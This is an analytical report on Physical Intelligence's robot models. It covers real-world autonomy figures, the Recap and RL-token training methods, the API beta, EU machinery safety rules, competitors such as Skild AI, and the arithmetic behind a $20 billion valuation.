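Weave's robot folds customers' laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, including shirts, shorts and pants in many sizes and fabrics. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), which credits its figures to Levine, names the business as Sea Breeze Cleaners and says the robot was 92% autonomous. Weave measures autonomy as a share of total time, not of clothes folded, so the robot needed a person for almost five minutes in every hour. Weave's remote specialists step in when a fold wouldn't otherwise be presentable.

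Ultra's robots pack online orders in its customers' warehouses, at a rate of 165 items an hour according to RoboHorizon. Ultra filmed one robot working a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is the share of time the robot worked without help, and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. Ultra has its own remote team, which steps in when the model makes a mistake. At 165 items an hour, even a 3% failure rate would mean the team had to handle about five problems an hour per robot.

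This is better evidence than a laboratory test because the laundry and orders belonged to real customers. But the post omits how many robots or hours of work the results cover, how long the laundromat runs lasted, and whether the filmed shift was typical. It leaves out a person's speed at the same job and the number of mistakes that reached customers. Both partners also sell robots that use the model, so they have a reason to present it well.

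The warehouse robotics company Nomagic has reported similar progress with its own vision-language-action model. According to Fortune (2026), the company says the model roughly halved how often its robots got stuck and called for help at Brack.Alltron, a Swiss online retailer. The retailer's founder says the robots can now work through nights and Sundays. A robot that can work those hours may be worth buying even if it is slower than a person.

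### How many robots one person can help

The cost of remote help depends on how often robots need it and how long it takes. New Atlas reports that Weave's home robot, Isaac 0, needs help with pants and pillowcases but not T-shirts, and that the company's specialists make corrections lasting 5 to 10 seconds. The laundromat robot may differ, but this is a plausible starting point.

The table uses made-up intervention rates for illustration. It assumes that a helper needs 15 seconds to see what has gone wrong before taking control, and spends at most half of each hour on calls. That limit keeps robots from waiting too long when several get stuck at once.

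| Interventions per robot per hour | Time in control each time | Autonomy | Helper's time per robot per hour | Robots per helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5 seconds | 92% | 15 minutes | 2 |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 92% | 7.5 minutes | 4 |
| 10 | 7.5 seconds | 98% | 3.75 minutes | 8 |
| 2 | 7.5 seconds | 99.6% | 45 seconds | 40 |

The first two robots are equally autonomous, but one needs twice as many helpers as the other. A business that replaces a worker with the first robot still pays half a helper's wage, plus the cost of the robot. If a robot needs only two interventions an hour, the business pays almost nothing for helpers. A customer therefore needs to know the number of interventions per hour, which the February post doesn't give. Weave reports interventions per load of laundry.

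### Recap: learning from practice

Physical Intelligence's main method for making robots more reliable is called Recap, and π\*0.6 is the model it produced. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe how it works:

1. The model starts with general training on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then learns the particular job from people who demonstrate it by teleoperation.
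2. The robot attempts the job hundreds of times. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes control when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover.
3. A second model, the value function, learns from these attempts to predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. It gives a very low score to situations that usually end in failure.
4. Software compares the predictions before and after each short stretch of movement. If the robot made enough progress, the movement gets the label "positive", and otherwise "negative". The expert's corrections always count as positive.
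5. The robot's model trains again on all the recordings, good and bad, with these labels in its prompt. When the robot is working, the prompt always asks for a positive movement.

The team can then repeat steps 2 to 5 with the improved model.

The fourth step solves a problem that researchers call credit assignment, which is working out which action caused a result. Suppose a robot is making espresso, and the value function predicts that it needs another 1,000 steps. After 50 steps, or one second, the prediction has fallen to 900:

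1,000 − 900 − 50 = +50

The robot is 50 steps further ahead than expected, so the movement was good. Now suppose that it instead picks up the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at a bad angle, and the prediction rises to 1,200:

1,000 − 1,200 − 50 = −250

The grasp gets a negative label, even though the robot won't fail until later, when it can't fit the portafilter into the machine. (The actual cutoff isn't zero. The team usually sets it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts counts as positive.)

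π0.7's labels work in a similar way, but people have to score the recordings and mark the mistakes. With Recap, a person judges only the whole attempt, and software works out which movements helped. This makes it cheaper to learn from large numbers of robots, as the founders' flywheel requires.

Amin and colleagues tested Recap on laundry, coffee and cardboard boxes. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished within a time limit.

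| Task | Time limit | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% after two rounds; success above 90% |
| Folding a button-up shirt | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success below 90% |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
| Assembling a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds; about 90% success at folding and at labeling |

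Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it rises when the robot works faster or fails less often. These gains are relative to a version of the model that had already learned each job from demonstrations, so they come from practice and corrections. For boxes, each round took 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert ready to step in. Throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second.

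The robots can also work for long periods, although one long run can't establish a failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours according to the paper, or from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. according to the company's post. Another assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. A third folded 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home, at a rate of fewer than 25 items an hour if this was the run of more than two hours that the paper describes.

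A success rate of 90% is a big improvement for research, but it still means that one drink in ten is late or spilled. If the failure rate starts at 10% and each round of practice halves it, reaching 0.1% takes seven rounds:

10% → 5% → 2.5% → 1.25% → 0.63% → 0.31% → 0.16% → 0.08%

Later rounds may also be harder, because the remaining failures are rarer and the robot has fewer examples to learn from.

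A specific, common mistake is easier to remove. In another test, the robot often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the two rounds took at most about 67 hours of robot time. But the test used one orange T-shirt, which always started flat on the table.

Recap also needs people to judge the attempts, make corrections and reset everything for the next try. π0.7 later matched these specialist models, but it depended on that work too.

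### Practicing the hardest few seconds

Many jobs are easy for a robot except for one short step. It may pick up a screwdriver without trouble, then fail to line it up with a tiny screw. In March 2026 the company published a method for this problem in *RL Token* (2026). The method trains a very small model to improve the difficult step and leaves the large model unchanged.

The small model needs the information the large model extracts from the cameras, but the large model's internal results contain far too many numbers to learn from quickly. The researchers therefore train an extra network to compress them into a single short summary, the RL token (RL stands for reinforcement learning). They train a second network to rebuild the original results from the summary, so the summary must keep the important information.

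The large model then proposes the robot's next movements, and the small one learns to edit them. Training rewards edits that lead to success and penalizes large departures from the proposal. The researchers hide the proposal half the time during training so that the small model doesn't just copy it. The small model can learn from each attempt almost immediately because its networks are small enough to update hundreds of times a second.

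The team tested four jobs: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable and plugging in a charger. Each job needed 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, then 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data. After practice, the robot did the difficult part up to three times faster, measured over 50 test attempts per job.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the company's post about the method, gives the median time to plug in the Ethernet cable in steps. At 50 steps a second, they convert to:

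- **Original model:** 228 steps, or 4.6 seconds
- **Person using teleoperation:** 146 steps, or 2.9 seconds
- **After practice:** 66 steps, or 1.3 seconds

Training took about two hours, including the time to reset the cable between attempts. The original model often touched the port, backed away and tried again. The trained one pushed the plug in smoothly, and if it missed, it kept pressing and wiggled the plug, which nobody had demonstrated. It used camera images and the arm's position and movement, with no touch sensors in the gripper. This is some evidence against Brooks's view that such methods won't produce dexterity, though plugging in a cable is only a small part of what a hand can do.

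The improvement is smaller over a whole job because the difficult part takes only 5 to 20 seconds of a task that lasts 30 to 120 seconds. Tripling the robot's speed during a 15-second difficult part, for example, saves 10 seconds of a one-minute task. The robot also succeeded less often when it had to do the whole task, because mistakes in picking things up carried over into the difficult part. Practice still raised the success rate for the whole task by 40% with the screw and 60% with the zip tie.

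The method suits a factory that repeats one precise movement thousands of times. It still needs a person to judge whether each attempt succeeded and, during training, to decide when the small model should take over.

### The API beta

Physical Intelligence's researchers worked closely with Weave and Ultra, but the company can't do that with thousands of customers. The API is meant to let customers improve the models themselves. Developers record demonstrations on their own robots and upload them, and the company's computers use them to fine-tune a model. That model runs in the cloud and sends movement commands to the robot. The developers watch where it fails, collect data to fix those failures, and repeat the process.

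According to Physical Intelligence's launch post, the users it worked with directly are Actor, AgRobotics, CloudChef, Ultra, Weave and a dairy business that it doesn't name. Those with early access to the API are Almond, Argon Robotics, Chef Robotics, Deft, Dream Machines, Formic, Foundry, Frontier Machines, General Instinct, Intuition.dev, Omakase, robot.com, Ultra and Yondu.

Almond is the clearest example of a customer working alone. It makes a two-armed robot called Axol and wants it to help build more Axols. After four days with the API, the team had a model that could remove rough edges from spacers, which are small parts used in Axol. Four days is very fast if each new robot job would otherwise need its own research team. But the post doesn't give the number of spacers the robot finished or spoiled, so the robot may have been far from ready for production.

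Actor has the most ambitious machine, a driverless wheel loader that scoops up material and tips it into a dump truck as part of a commercial job in Utah. A bad scoop does little harm, but driving into the truck or a person would be far worse, so a success rate alone would be a poor measure of the loader's safety.

The company admits that some of these early deployments had network problems. *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？* ("Has the OpenAI of Robotics Arrived?"), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, points out that customers will have to pay for a reliable connection as well as for the model. It also says that many industrial customers want to run models on their own premises because they can't let their data leave.

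Customers also have to know which data to collect. Li (2026) argues in *具身智能，也到了 API 时刻？*, an article about the new robot APIs, that developers who are told to "collect more data" also need to find the step at which the robot fails, decide whether to demonstrate a recovery from that point, and check that the next version is better. Li estimates that only about a thousand people in China can use the existing training tools well. That supports the case for a service that makes the tools easier to use, but it also suggests that many customers will need more help than an API provides.

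Dexmal, the Chinese company that helped run the RoboChallenge tests, offers a similar service that includes training with Recap. It reports a success rate above 99% for robots that load more than 1,200 parcels an hour onto a sorting line. Even at 99%, a robot handling 1,200 parcels an hour would get 12 wrong. Loading parcels may be easier than Ultra's packing, so the speeds aren't comparable.

### Why deployments haven't meant revenue

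Ultra calls its robots "revenue-generating", but the revenue is what warehouses pay Ultra for the robots' work. Ultra doesn't necessarily pay Physical Intelligence for the model. The February post describes the two partners as collaborators who helped test the models in real conditions, and doesn't mention payment.

The API was also only two weeks old, and in beta, when Bloomberg published its report. Developers have to apply for access, and TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in late October that the company had published no prices. This fits Hausman's plan to put research before sales.

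An entrepreneur interviewed in the same article thinks that robot makers will pay to test the API, but that the businesses using the robots may find a permanent fee too expensive. He was talking mainly about China, where lower wages make it harder for a robot to save money. The article also describes a likely dispute over contracts. Customers prefer to pay for a finished job and want to know who will compensate them if the robot fails, but a supplier that provides only a model and a record of what happened leaves that risk with someone else.

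The lack of revenue is therefore not good evidence that the robots work badly, but the deployments don't show that anyone will pay Physical Intelligence much for its models. Skild AI's reported sales suggest that some businesses will pay for this kind of software.

### Safety approval

A robot that does its job reliably must also be safe around people. Before selling a machine in the European Union, a manufacturer must assess its risks and declare that it meets the legal safety requirements. Popa (2026) explains in *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* that these rules will change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the existing directive. For the first time, the rules will cover safety functions based on AI and machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning that their behavior can change after they are sold.

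How much this affects a robot that uses Physical Intelligence's models may depend on what the model controls. If a separate conventional system stops the arm whenever a person comes too close, a mistake by the model might ruin a shirt without hurting anyone. The manufacturer has a harder time showing that the robot is safe if the model itself has to detect the person and stop the arm.

How the model learns may also matter. A fine-tuned model stays the same until somebody replaces it, so a manufacturer can test each version before use. The RL token method changes a robot's behavior after individual attempts, and the company says this kind of learning could run during deployment. That looks much closer to self-evolving behavior. Updates through the API raise a similar difficulty. Physical Intelligence plans to improve the underlying models quickly, but a manufacturer may need to repeat its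 safety tests before accepting a new version.

The laundromat and the warehouses in the February post are in the United States, so the EU rules don't apply to them. To sell in Europe, a robot maker will have to show that its machine is safe even when the model makes a mistake, and a high average success rate can't prove that.

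## Will the profit go to the maker of the model?

Even if robots do profitable work, Physical Intelligence may get only a small part of the profit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laundromat pays $40,000 a year for a robot that folds clothes. The hardware costs $15,000 a year, and remote helpers and repairs cost another $15,000. The company that runs the robot and the supplier of its model divide the remaining $10,000. If only one model can do the job, its supplier can ask for nearly all of that money. If three models do it equally well, competition will push the price of the model down toward the cost of the computing, and the rest will go to the company that runs the robot or to the laundromat.

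### Three business designs

Physical Intelligence wants to supply its model to everyone who makes or runs robots. Its best argument is that physical work is too varied for any one company to try every use for a robot, so it has to let others use its models to find out what robots could do. Sacra adds that if a model has more uses, the company can spread the cost of developing it over more customers. In the 钛媒体 article, Chen Xiangyu, an early member of another robotics startup, compares the company to Momenta, which sells driving software to many carmakers and builds no cars.

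Skild AI, a Pittsburgh startup, also makes a general model and no robots, but it sells working deployments. *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics*, its September 2026 post, argues that a company can't put off deployment until the research is finished, because it learns only at a customer's site who will install the robot, repair it and update it when the work changes. Skild AI's model took a week to cook its first egg, then two months to do so reliably with different eggs and equipment. The company also points out that a robot with 99.9% accuracy is useless on a factory line if it is ten times too slow, because it holds up every other station.

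Hausman thinks early commercial work traps a robotics company in one application. Skild AI takes nearly the opposite view, and its answer is to train the general model on data from many specialized deployments. It argues that another thousand examples of opening the same bottle may teach the bottle-opening robot nothing but still help a model that is learning hundreds of jobs. That is plausible, but the company gives no measurements to support it.

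Figure AI, Tesla and Genesis AI build the robot and the model together. Their best argument is that they can design the body to suit the data, while a company that supplies only the model has to cope with whatever arms, grippers and cameras its customers have chosen. Genesis AI, for example, makes its own model, simulator and robot, along with a human-sized robotic hand and a matching glove that records people's movements. Voss (2026), in *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*, reports that the company raised the money on 17 November but had published no independent tests of how well its robot's skills carry over to new tasks.

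The article uses plugging in a cable to show why the parts need to fit together. After practice, Physical Intelligence's robot did the last part of that job in 1.3 seconds with an ordinary gripper, so designing all the parts together isn't always necessary. Designing them together may matter more for hands with fingers.

An entrepreneur told 钛媒体 he thinks the advantage of building everything will fade. Only a few companies now make a good three-fingered hand, he says, but there could be a dozen next year. Once anyone can buy good hands, sensors and models, the company that combines them will be worth less, as happened to personal computer makers.

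That comparison helps Physical Intelligence only if the company has few competitors. Microsoft and Intel made large profits from personal computers because computer makers had hardly any alternatives to Windows and Intel's processors. Memory chip makers were specialists too, but they had many competitors and often earned very little. Levine's comparison of a robot model to an operating system assumes that Physical Intelligence will be in Microsoft's position.

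### Skild AI's revenue

Skild AI is the nearest comparison because it sells the same kind of intelligence and has customers. On 10 September 2026, ten months after its first commercial deployment, it announced a revenue run rate of $100 million. It said it had more than 60 paying customers, in work such as deliveries, security, food preparation and factory assembly. Popa reports that Skild's software ran on hundreds of robots, and that eight companies had been using it earlier in the year.

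For 2025, Skild AI's president gave revenue of about $30 million. The company appears to have more than tripled its sales, but the two figures measure different things. Tutova (2026), in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*, writes that the $30 million came in less than six months. Scaled up to a year in the same way as the newer figure, that is:

$30 million × 2 = $60 million or more

On that basis, revenue grew by two thirds at most while the number of customers grew more than sevenfold. The newer customers may be paying much less than the first ones, perhaps because they are still running trials. The early revenue may also have included large one-off payments.

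The dates also don't quite fit. Ten months before the announcement was November 2025, so either Skild AI earned nearly all of the $30 million in the last two months of the year, or some of it came from work the company doesn't count as commercial deployment.

The run rate could include several kinds of income. Skild AI's post uses both "annual revenue run rate" and ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue. Recurring revenue comes from continuing contracts, while a run rate can also count one-time payments as if they repeated every month. If a company takes in $5 million from subscriptions and $3.3 million for installing robots in one month, its run rate is about $100 million, but its recurring revenue is only $60 million a year.

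Skild AI says 10% of its revenue comes from mobility and 4% from "Fetch solutions", a category it doesn't explain. It gives no breakdown of the other 86%. Simple division gives some idea of what customers are buying:

$100 million ÷ 60 customers = about $1.7 million per customer per year

$100 million ÷ 900 robots = about $111,000 per robot per year

The second line uses 900 robots because that is near the top of what "hundreds" could mean, and fewer robots would make the average per robot higher. Even with 900, the average is high for software alone and closer to Emergence's figure of $150,000 to $200,000 for deploying a standard industrial arm. So the total probably includes engineering, installation or development contracts, and perhaps hardware. If so, $100 million of Skild AI's revenue is worth less than $100 million from an API, because more of it is spent on staff and equipment.

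Skild AI released S1, its newest model, about two weeks before the announcement, so little of the revenue can have come from it. S1 learns a job from one video of a person doing it. The company's president said the model should be ready to install in 2027 (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*). He said the best example of a customer test was at Nvidia's Houston factory. The earlier model had needed three days of data collection to reach 95% accuracy there, and S1 reached 98.9% with three hours of data.

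The factory is a demanding place to test a robot, but Nvidia is an investor in Skild AI as well as a customer. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Skild AI Valued Above $14 Billion in New Round* (2026) lists it among the participants in the January round. Two other well-known projects in the September post are at an earlier stage. Skild AI is "working towards" deployment at the Japanese manufacturer Sumitomo Wiring Systems, and is running a pilot in commercial kitchens with the trading company Mitsui.

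Still, more than 60 companies are paying for robots that run on a general model, which is better evidence of demand than anything Physical Intelligence has published. It is weaker evidence that companies would pay for a model alone and have someone else install it and make it work.

### Free and compressed copies

An older Physical Intelligence model is one of the cheapest competitors to the company's API. The company published the code and weights of π0 in February 2025 and those of π0.5 later. Hugging Face lists π0.5 under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone modify the model and use it commercially for free. The company can't revoke that permission for people who already have a copy.

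Running the free models is also cheap. Physical Intelligence says the models need a little over 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a single gaming card is enough. A light form of fine-tuning also works on that card, and only full fine-tuning requires a data-center chip. When Physical Intelligence released π0, it expected people mainly to fine-tune it with small or medium amounts of their own data. The API now offers that kind of fine-tuning as a service.

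Customers can run π0.5 on their own computers for free and compare it with the API. They would pay for the API to get the newer models and to avoid building the software that handles data and training. The newer models are much better in the company's own tests, but the free one may be good enough for a simple job.

Other companies can also improve the free models. In early December 2026, AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a news list, reported that Multiverse Computing had made two versions of π0.5 that are 60% smaller. Both run on an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer that fits inside a robot, while the original ran out of memory on it. Multiverse says they score higher than the original on three public benchmarks. Such a model may be more useful to a robot with a poor connection than a better model in a data center, but Physical Intelligence earns nothing from the smaller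 versions.

Giving the models away also benefits the company. Thousands of developers can learn to work with π models before they buy anything, and researchers use π0.5 as a standard baseline in their tests. But each free release sets a minimum quality that paid models have to beat, so the company has to keep improving its models just to maintain its price.

### The price of an hour

Physical Intelligence hasn't published a price, but a competitor has. Dream Labs, a San Francisco startup whose core team mostly came from Nvidia, opened an API for its Dream-1 model in the same month. Li reports that it charges by the time the robot works and sells fine-tuning as well. Its price reportedly starts at $3 an hour, which adds up to:

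2,000 hours (one shift) × $3 = $6,000 per robot per year

8,760 hours (day and night) × $3 = $26,280 per robot per year

Even the second figure is less than a quarter of Skild AI's average per robot. The two companies sell different things, but the difference suggests how much of the money could go to whoever makes the robot work on site.

A price of $3 an hour could be very profitable for Physical Intelligence or lose money, depending on how customers use the model. In its simplest form, π0.7 takes 38 milliseconds to compute a chunk of movement, and many robots need a new chunk only every half second. One H100 chip could therefore serve up to 13 robots, if their requests arrived in perfect order. With its memory and generated pictures, the model takes 127 milliseconds, so the chip could serve three robots, which would share four more chips for the pictures. If each chip costs $3 an hour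 to rent, the computing costs are:

Simplest form: $3 ÷ 13 = $0.23 per robot per hour

With memory and pictures: 5 × $3 ÷ 3 = $5 per robot per hour

The chip price is an assumption, and real use would be less orderly. But the difference is large enough that a single hourly price for every job seems unlikely. Smaller models and cheaper chips would lower these costs for competitors too.

The APIs also make the models easier to compare. A robot maker can now fine-tune several of them on the same recordings, run them on the same robot and see which does best. 钛媒体 reports that Chinese model companies worry that customers could use the results to demand lower prices. If Physical Intelligence's models are clearly the best, the same comparisons would help it charge more.

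### Larger competitors

Several much larger companies could sell robot models cheaply because they make their money elsewhere. The clearest case is Nvidia, which sells the chips that train and run robot models, so it benefits when good models are cheap and more people build robots. It has published earlier versions of its general robot model, GR00T, for anyone to download. Around 1 December 2026 it unveiled GR00T 2 and a new chip for machines that work near people. It also invests in Skild AI, which builds on Nvidia's technology, and can profit whichever model succeeds.

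Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics in March 2025 and has been selling its work to robot makers since. It updated the models in November 2026 and said it was testing them in humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines, according to InternetUA's *Китайські компанії DeepSeek і Moonshot розробляють фізичний ШІ для роботів* (2026). The article, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, calls Google the leader in the field. Google DeepMind's parent company also has a stake in Physical Intelligence through CapitalG.

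OpenAI, another of the company's investors, is hiring engineers to develop robot parts, but its language models may be the more immediate threat. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in October that GPT-6 had helped robots make progress in planning tasks and finding their way around. If customers prefer to plan tasks with a model like GPT-6 instead of π0.7's high-level policy, Physical Intelligence would be left selling only the part of its model that controls movement. That part is harder to replace, and a language model company would need a lot of robot data to do so.

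In China, the language model companies DeepSeek and Moonshot have started hiring researchers for robot models. Global Times' *Giving AI models bodies* (2026) describes a DeepSeek vacancy that covers robot data, model training and robot control. DeepSeek has also invested in robotics companies. 凤凰网's *教完聊天教干活* (2026) ("After Teaching AI to Chat, Teaching It to Work") reports that DeepSeek received about $21 million of Unitree shares when Unitree went public in August, and that the two agreed to work together on models for humanoids. In October, DeepSeek took part in the first funding round of another startup, Grid Robotics.

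A job advertisement is only an early step towards a working robot model, and InternetUA describes Moonshot's robotics team as small. But both companies have published the weights of their leading language models. If they did the same with a good robot model, customers would have another free alternative. They are also close to many possible users, since Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026.

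Some of those robot makers would rather not buy a model from anyone, and the Business Times' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves* (2026) describes them as racing to train their own. Figure AI, an American company, worked with OpenAI on the intelligence for its humanoids, then ended the partnership to develop its own models. A large robot maker that depends on a supplier's model has a strong reason to do the same, so smaller customers may be more loyal.

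### What could protect a leader

Physical Intelligence's main protection is data that others don't have. It can publish a model's weights but keep the training recordings private, so a rival with a copy of π0.5 still can't use them to train a better model. The clearest evidence that private data matters comes from Figure. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials in unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behavior.

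This is a large effect, but Figure ran the test itself and didn't include a competitor with a different collection. The missing data also came from people, so another company could record something similar without having any robots at work. Physical Intelligence's robot recordings are slower to copy, but a rival with enough money can still pay people to make more, and methods that get more out of the same data help every company.

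Feedback from customers would be harder to buy. Ultra reports that its warehouse robots packed more items an hour with a version of π0.6 trained on Ultra's data from the start. As with Weave's laundry data, this shows that sharing data helps the customer that shares it, but not that it helps anyone else.

The company also learns only from use it can see. People who run π0.5 or one of Multiverse's copies on their own computers send nothing back unless they choose to. The API gives Physical Intelligence more feedback than its free models do, but Skild AI may learn more from each robot because it deals with problems at the customer's site.

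A customer that has fine-tuned a model might be reluctant to leave. With the API, the model runs on Physical Intelligence's service, so a customer that moves to another supplier would have to train a new one. It would keep its original recordings, though, and recording demonstrations is often the most expensive part. Li notes that Dexmal's competing service accepts data in LeRobot v3, a common format, so a customer that stores its recordings in that format can reuse them.

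If a customer can start using a model quickly, it can probably switch to a competitor's quickly too. Almond had a model that could work on its spacers after four days with the API. If a competitor's service is just as easy to use, Almond could try it in about a week. Skild AI wants to make switching even easier. According to NVIDIA, Skild AI's S1 learns from a video without updating its weights. A customer may therefore have no fine-tuned model to replace. That would make it easier for customers to leave Physical Intelligence for Skild AI, but also to leave Skild AI for another company with a similar method.

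Switching models is harder once robots are in daily use. The customer has to test the new model at every site, retrain its remote helpers to handle different mistakes and perhaps repeat its safety assessment. A manager whose robots work at 96% autonomy won't risk that to save a dollar an hour. But under Physical Intelligence's arrangement, the warehouse is Ultra's customer. Ultra has already moved its robots from π0 to π0.5 and then π0.6, and it could move them to a competitor's model without the warehouse having to change anything. Skild AI would be harder for its customers to replace, because it also helps to get the robots working.

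### Who owns the uploaded data

The value of feedback depends on whether Physical Intelligence may use what customers upload. The API's terms don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell who owns the recordings, whether the company may train its general models on them, or whether a customer can take its fine-tuned model elsewhere. In its launch post, the company says only that it learns more about improving its models the more people use them. It could do that by studying where the models fail, without training on customers' recordings. Sacra points out that releasing open models doesn't automatically give the company the right to customers' data.

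Intrinsic, a robot software company that began inside Alphabet, has published terms for a more limited arrangement. The terms, written for the EU Data Act, a law on data from connected machines, call whoever owns or rents the robot the "User" and Intrinsic the "Data Holder", which has limited rights to use the data. This doesn't settle what Physical Intelligence may do, because the law may not cover demonstrations that a customer records to train a model.

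Some customers will refuse to share their data, whatever the contract says. An engineer in the article by 钛媒体 says that recordings of real work, especially of failures, are often a robotics company's most valuable property. If Physical Intelligence trained on them, the robotics company would be helping to build a model that also serves its competitors. The engineer expects the strongest companies to be the least willing to hand over their data. They also do the most varied work, which Levine considers the most useful for training.

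Weave and Ultra shared their data as early partners and got a better model in return, so some companies will accept that exchange. A warehouse operator with an ordinary API account may instead want a discount for its data, and Physical Intelligence would then be paying for the data that is supposed to protect its prices.

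## What revenue would justify the price?

Physical Intelligence reportedly has no sales to compare with the proposed $20 billion valuation. Investors can still estimate how many robots would have to run on the company's models to produce the return they want. The inputs below are assumptions, not figures from the company or its investors.

### From $20 billion to a million robots

Start with an investor who wants to earn 30% a year and sell after seven years:

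$20 billion × 1.3⁷ = $125.5 billion

Then assume that the company will be worth ten times its yearly revenue by that time:

$125.5 billion ÷ 10 = $12.55 billion a year

Finally, assume that it charges $3 for each hour a robot works, the reported starting price of Dream Labs' rival service, and that each robot works 4,000 hours a year, or two eight-hour shifts on 250 days:

$3 × 4,000 = $12,000 per robot per year

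$12.55 billion ÷ $12,000 = 1.05 million robots

None of these inputs is extreme, but all are debatable. Venture investors aim for high returns because many of their companies fail. Ten times revenue is a price for a company still growing fast. If the company kept a quarter of its revenue as profit, buyers would be paying 40 times profit. The $12,000 is more than the $10,000 that the laundromat in the earlier example had left for the robot's operator and the model's supplier combined.

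The calculation also leaves out dilution, which shrinks existing investors' stakes whenever the company sells new shares. Four later rounds that each sold 8.5% of the company would leave today's investors with about 70% of their stake, so the company would have to be worth $179 billion for them to earn the same return.

Robotics companies can need a lot of new money. *Figure Commits $3.5 Billion To Nvidia-Backed Nscale* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Figure AI promised to spend $3.5 billion on computing after raising only $1.9 billion in total. *Figure AI Investment from Nvidia Values Firm at $38B* (Blake, 2026) reports that Figure was in talks in October at a pre-money valuation of $38 billion. If Figure paid for the computing by selling shares at that valuation, it would give up about 8% of the company, or nearly 16% at half that valuation.

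The table changes the inputs one at a time, then several together.

| Change to the assumptions | Company value needed | Yearly revenue needed | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $125.5 billion | $12.55 billion | 1.05 million |
| 20% return | $71.7 billion | $7.2 billion | 600,000 |
| Ten years instead of seven | $275.7 billion | $27.6 billion | 2.3 million |
| Five times revenue | $125.5 billion | $25.1 billion | 2.1 million |
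| Twenty times revenue | $125.5 billion | $6.3 billion | 520,000 |
| $1 an hour | $125.5 billion | $12.55 billion | 3.1 million |
| $10 an hour | $125.5 billion | $12.55 billion | 310,000 |
| 30% dilution | $179.3 billion | $17.9 billion | 1.5 million |
| 20% return, twenty times revenue, $10 an hour | $71.7 billion | $3.6 billion | 90,000 |
| Five times revenue, $1 an hour, 30% dilution | $179.3 billion | $35.9 billion | 9 million |

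The calculation shows what someone defending the $20 billion price has to believe, but it can't show that the price is wrong, because the last two rows differ by a factor of 100. The hourly price has the widest range of the four inputs, and it depends on whether competitors can sell something just as good.

### How many robots there are

The base case needs a million robots, about a fifth as many as the world's factories now use. Factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

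Most of those machines already do their jobs with fixed programs, so new robots are a better comparison. The federation expects annual installations to grow about 7% a year, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. If that growth continued, factories would install about 6.1 million robots from 2027 to 2033, and one in six would have to run on Physical Intelligence's models.

China accounted for 59% of installations in 2025. If factories there mostly chose Chinese models, the company would need about two in five of the new robots everywhere else. The United States installed almost 38,500 robots in 2025. Even if each had brought in $12,000, the total would have been only $462 million.

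The federation counts service robots separately. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of its press release, gives sales of almost 250,000 for professional use in 2025. Nearly half of these carry goods around, and most of the next two groups guide visitors or clean floors. A model whose strength is handling objects has little to offer such machines. Buyers took only about 7,000 full-size humanoids, and the federation says most humanoid applications are still specialized and often need teleoperation. (The number is rising fast. Chinese companies made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, though that may include smaller ones.)

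According to the release, renting out robots as a service is already the main business model for professional service robots in the United States. This favors the company because customers there are used to continuing payments.

The price therefore makes sense only if robots spread into work that they hardly do today. Supporters expect that to happen. Revenue of $12.55 billion would be less than a thousandth of what CapitalG says the world spends on physical labor, and about half of what Patel estimates language-model companies took in during 2025. But it is 125 times Skild AI's run rate, and Physical Intelligence would have to reach it from no revenue in seven years.

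### The price as a bet

An investor might answer that nobody has to expect a million robots. As with the one-in-ten chance of a $200 billion company mentioned earlier, a smaller chance of a bigger success could be worth the money:

5% × $400 billion = $20 billion

This is a sound way to think about a risky company, but it can justify almost any price. Raising the assumed chance of success from 3% to 5% is enough to move the company's value from $12 billion, close to the $11.5 billion at which it reportedly raised money earlier in the year, to $20 billion. The assumed payoff is just as easy to change. Someone picturing a market of tens of trillions of dollars could imagine a $1 trillion company, and a 5% chance of that is worth $50 billion.

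This calculation also leaves out the time investors would have to wait. If reaching $400 billion takes seven years and investors could earn 10% a year elsewhere, the company's expected value in seven years has to be $39 billion to justify $20 billion today. That requires about a 10% chance of reaching $400 billion. Using the 30% target return here would count some of the risk of failure twice, because that target is partly meant to make up for failures. With 30% dilution, the required chance rises to about 14%.

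A $400 billion company valued at ten times revenue has $40 billion in annual sales. At $12,000 per robot, that requires about 3.3 million robots. An investor who finds this hard to picture should probably lower the 5% probability.

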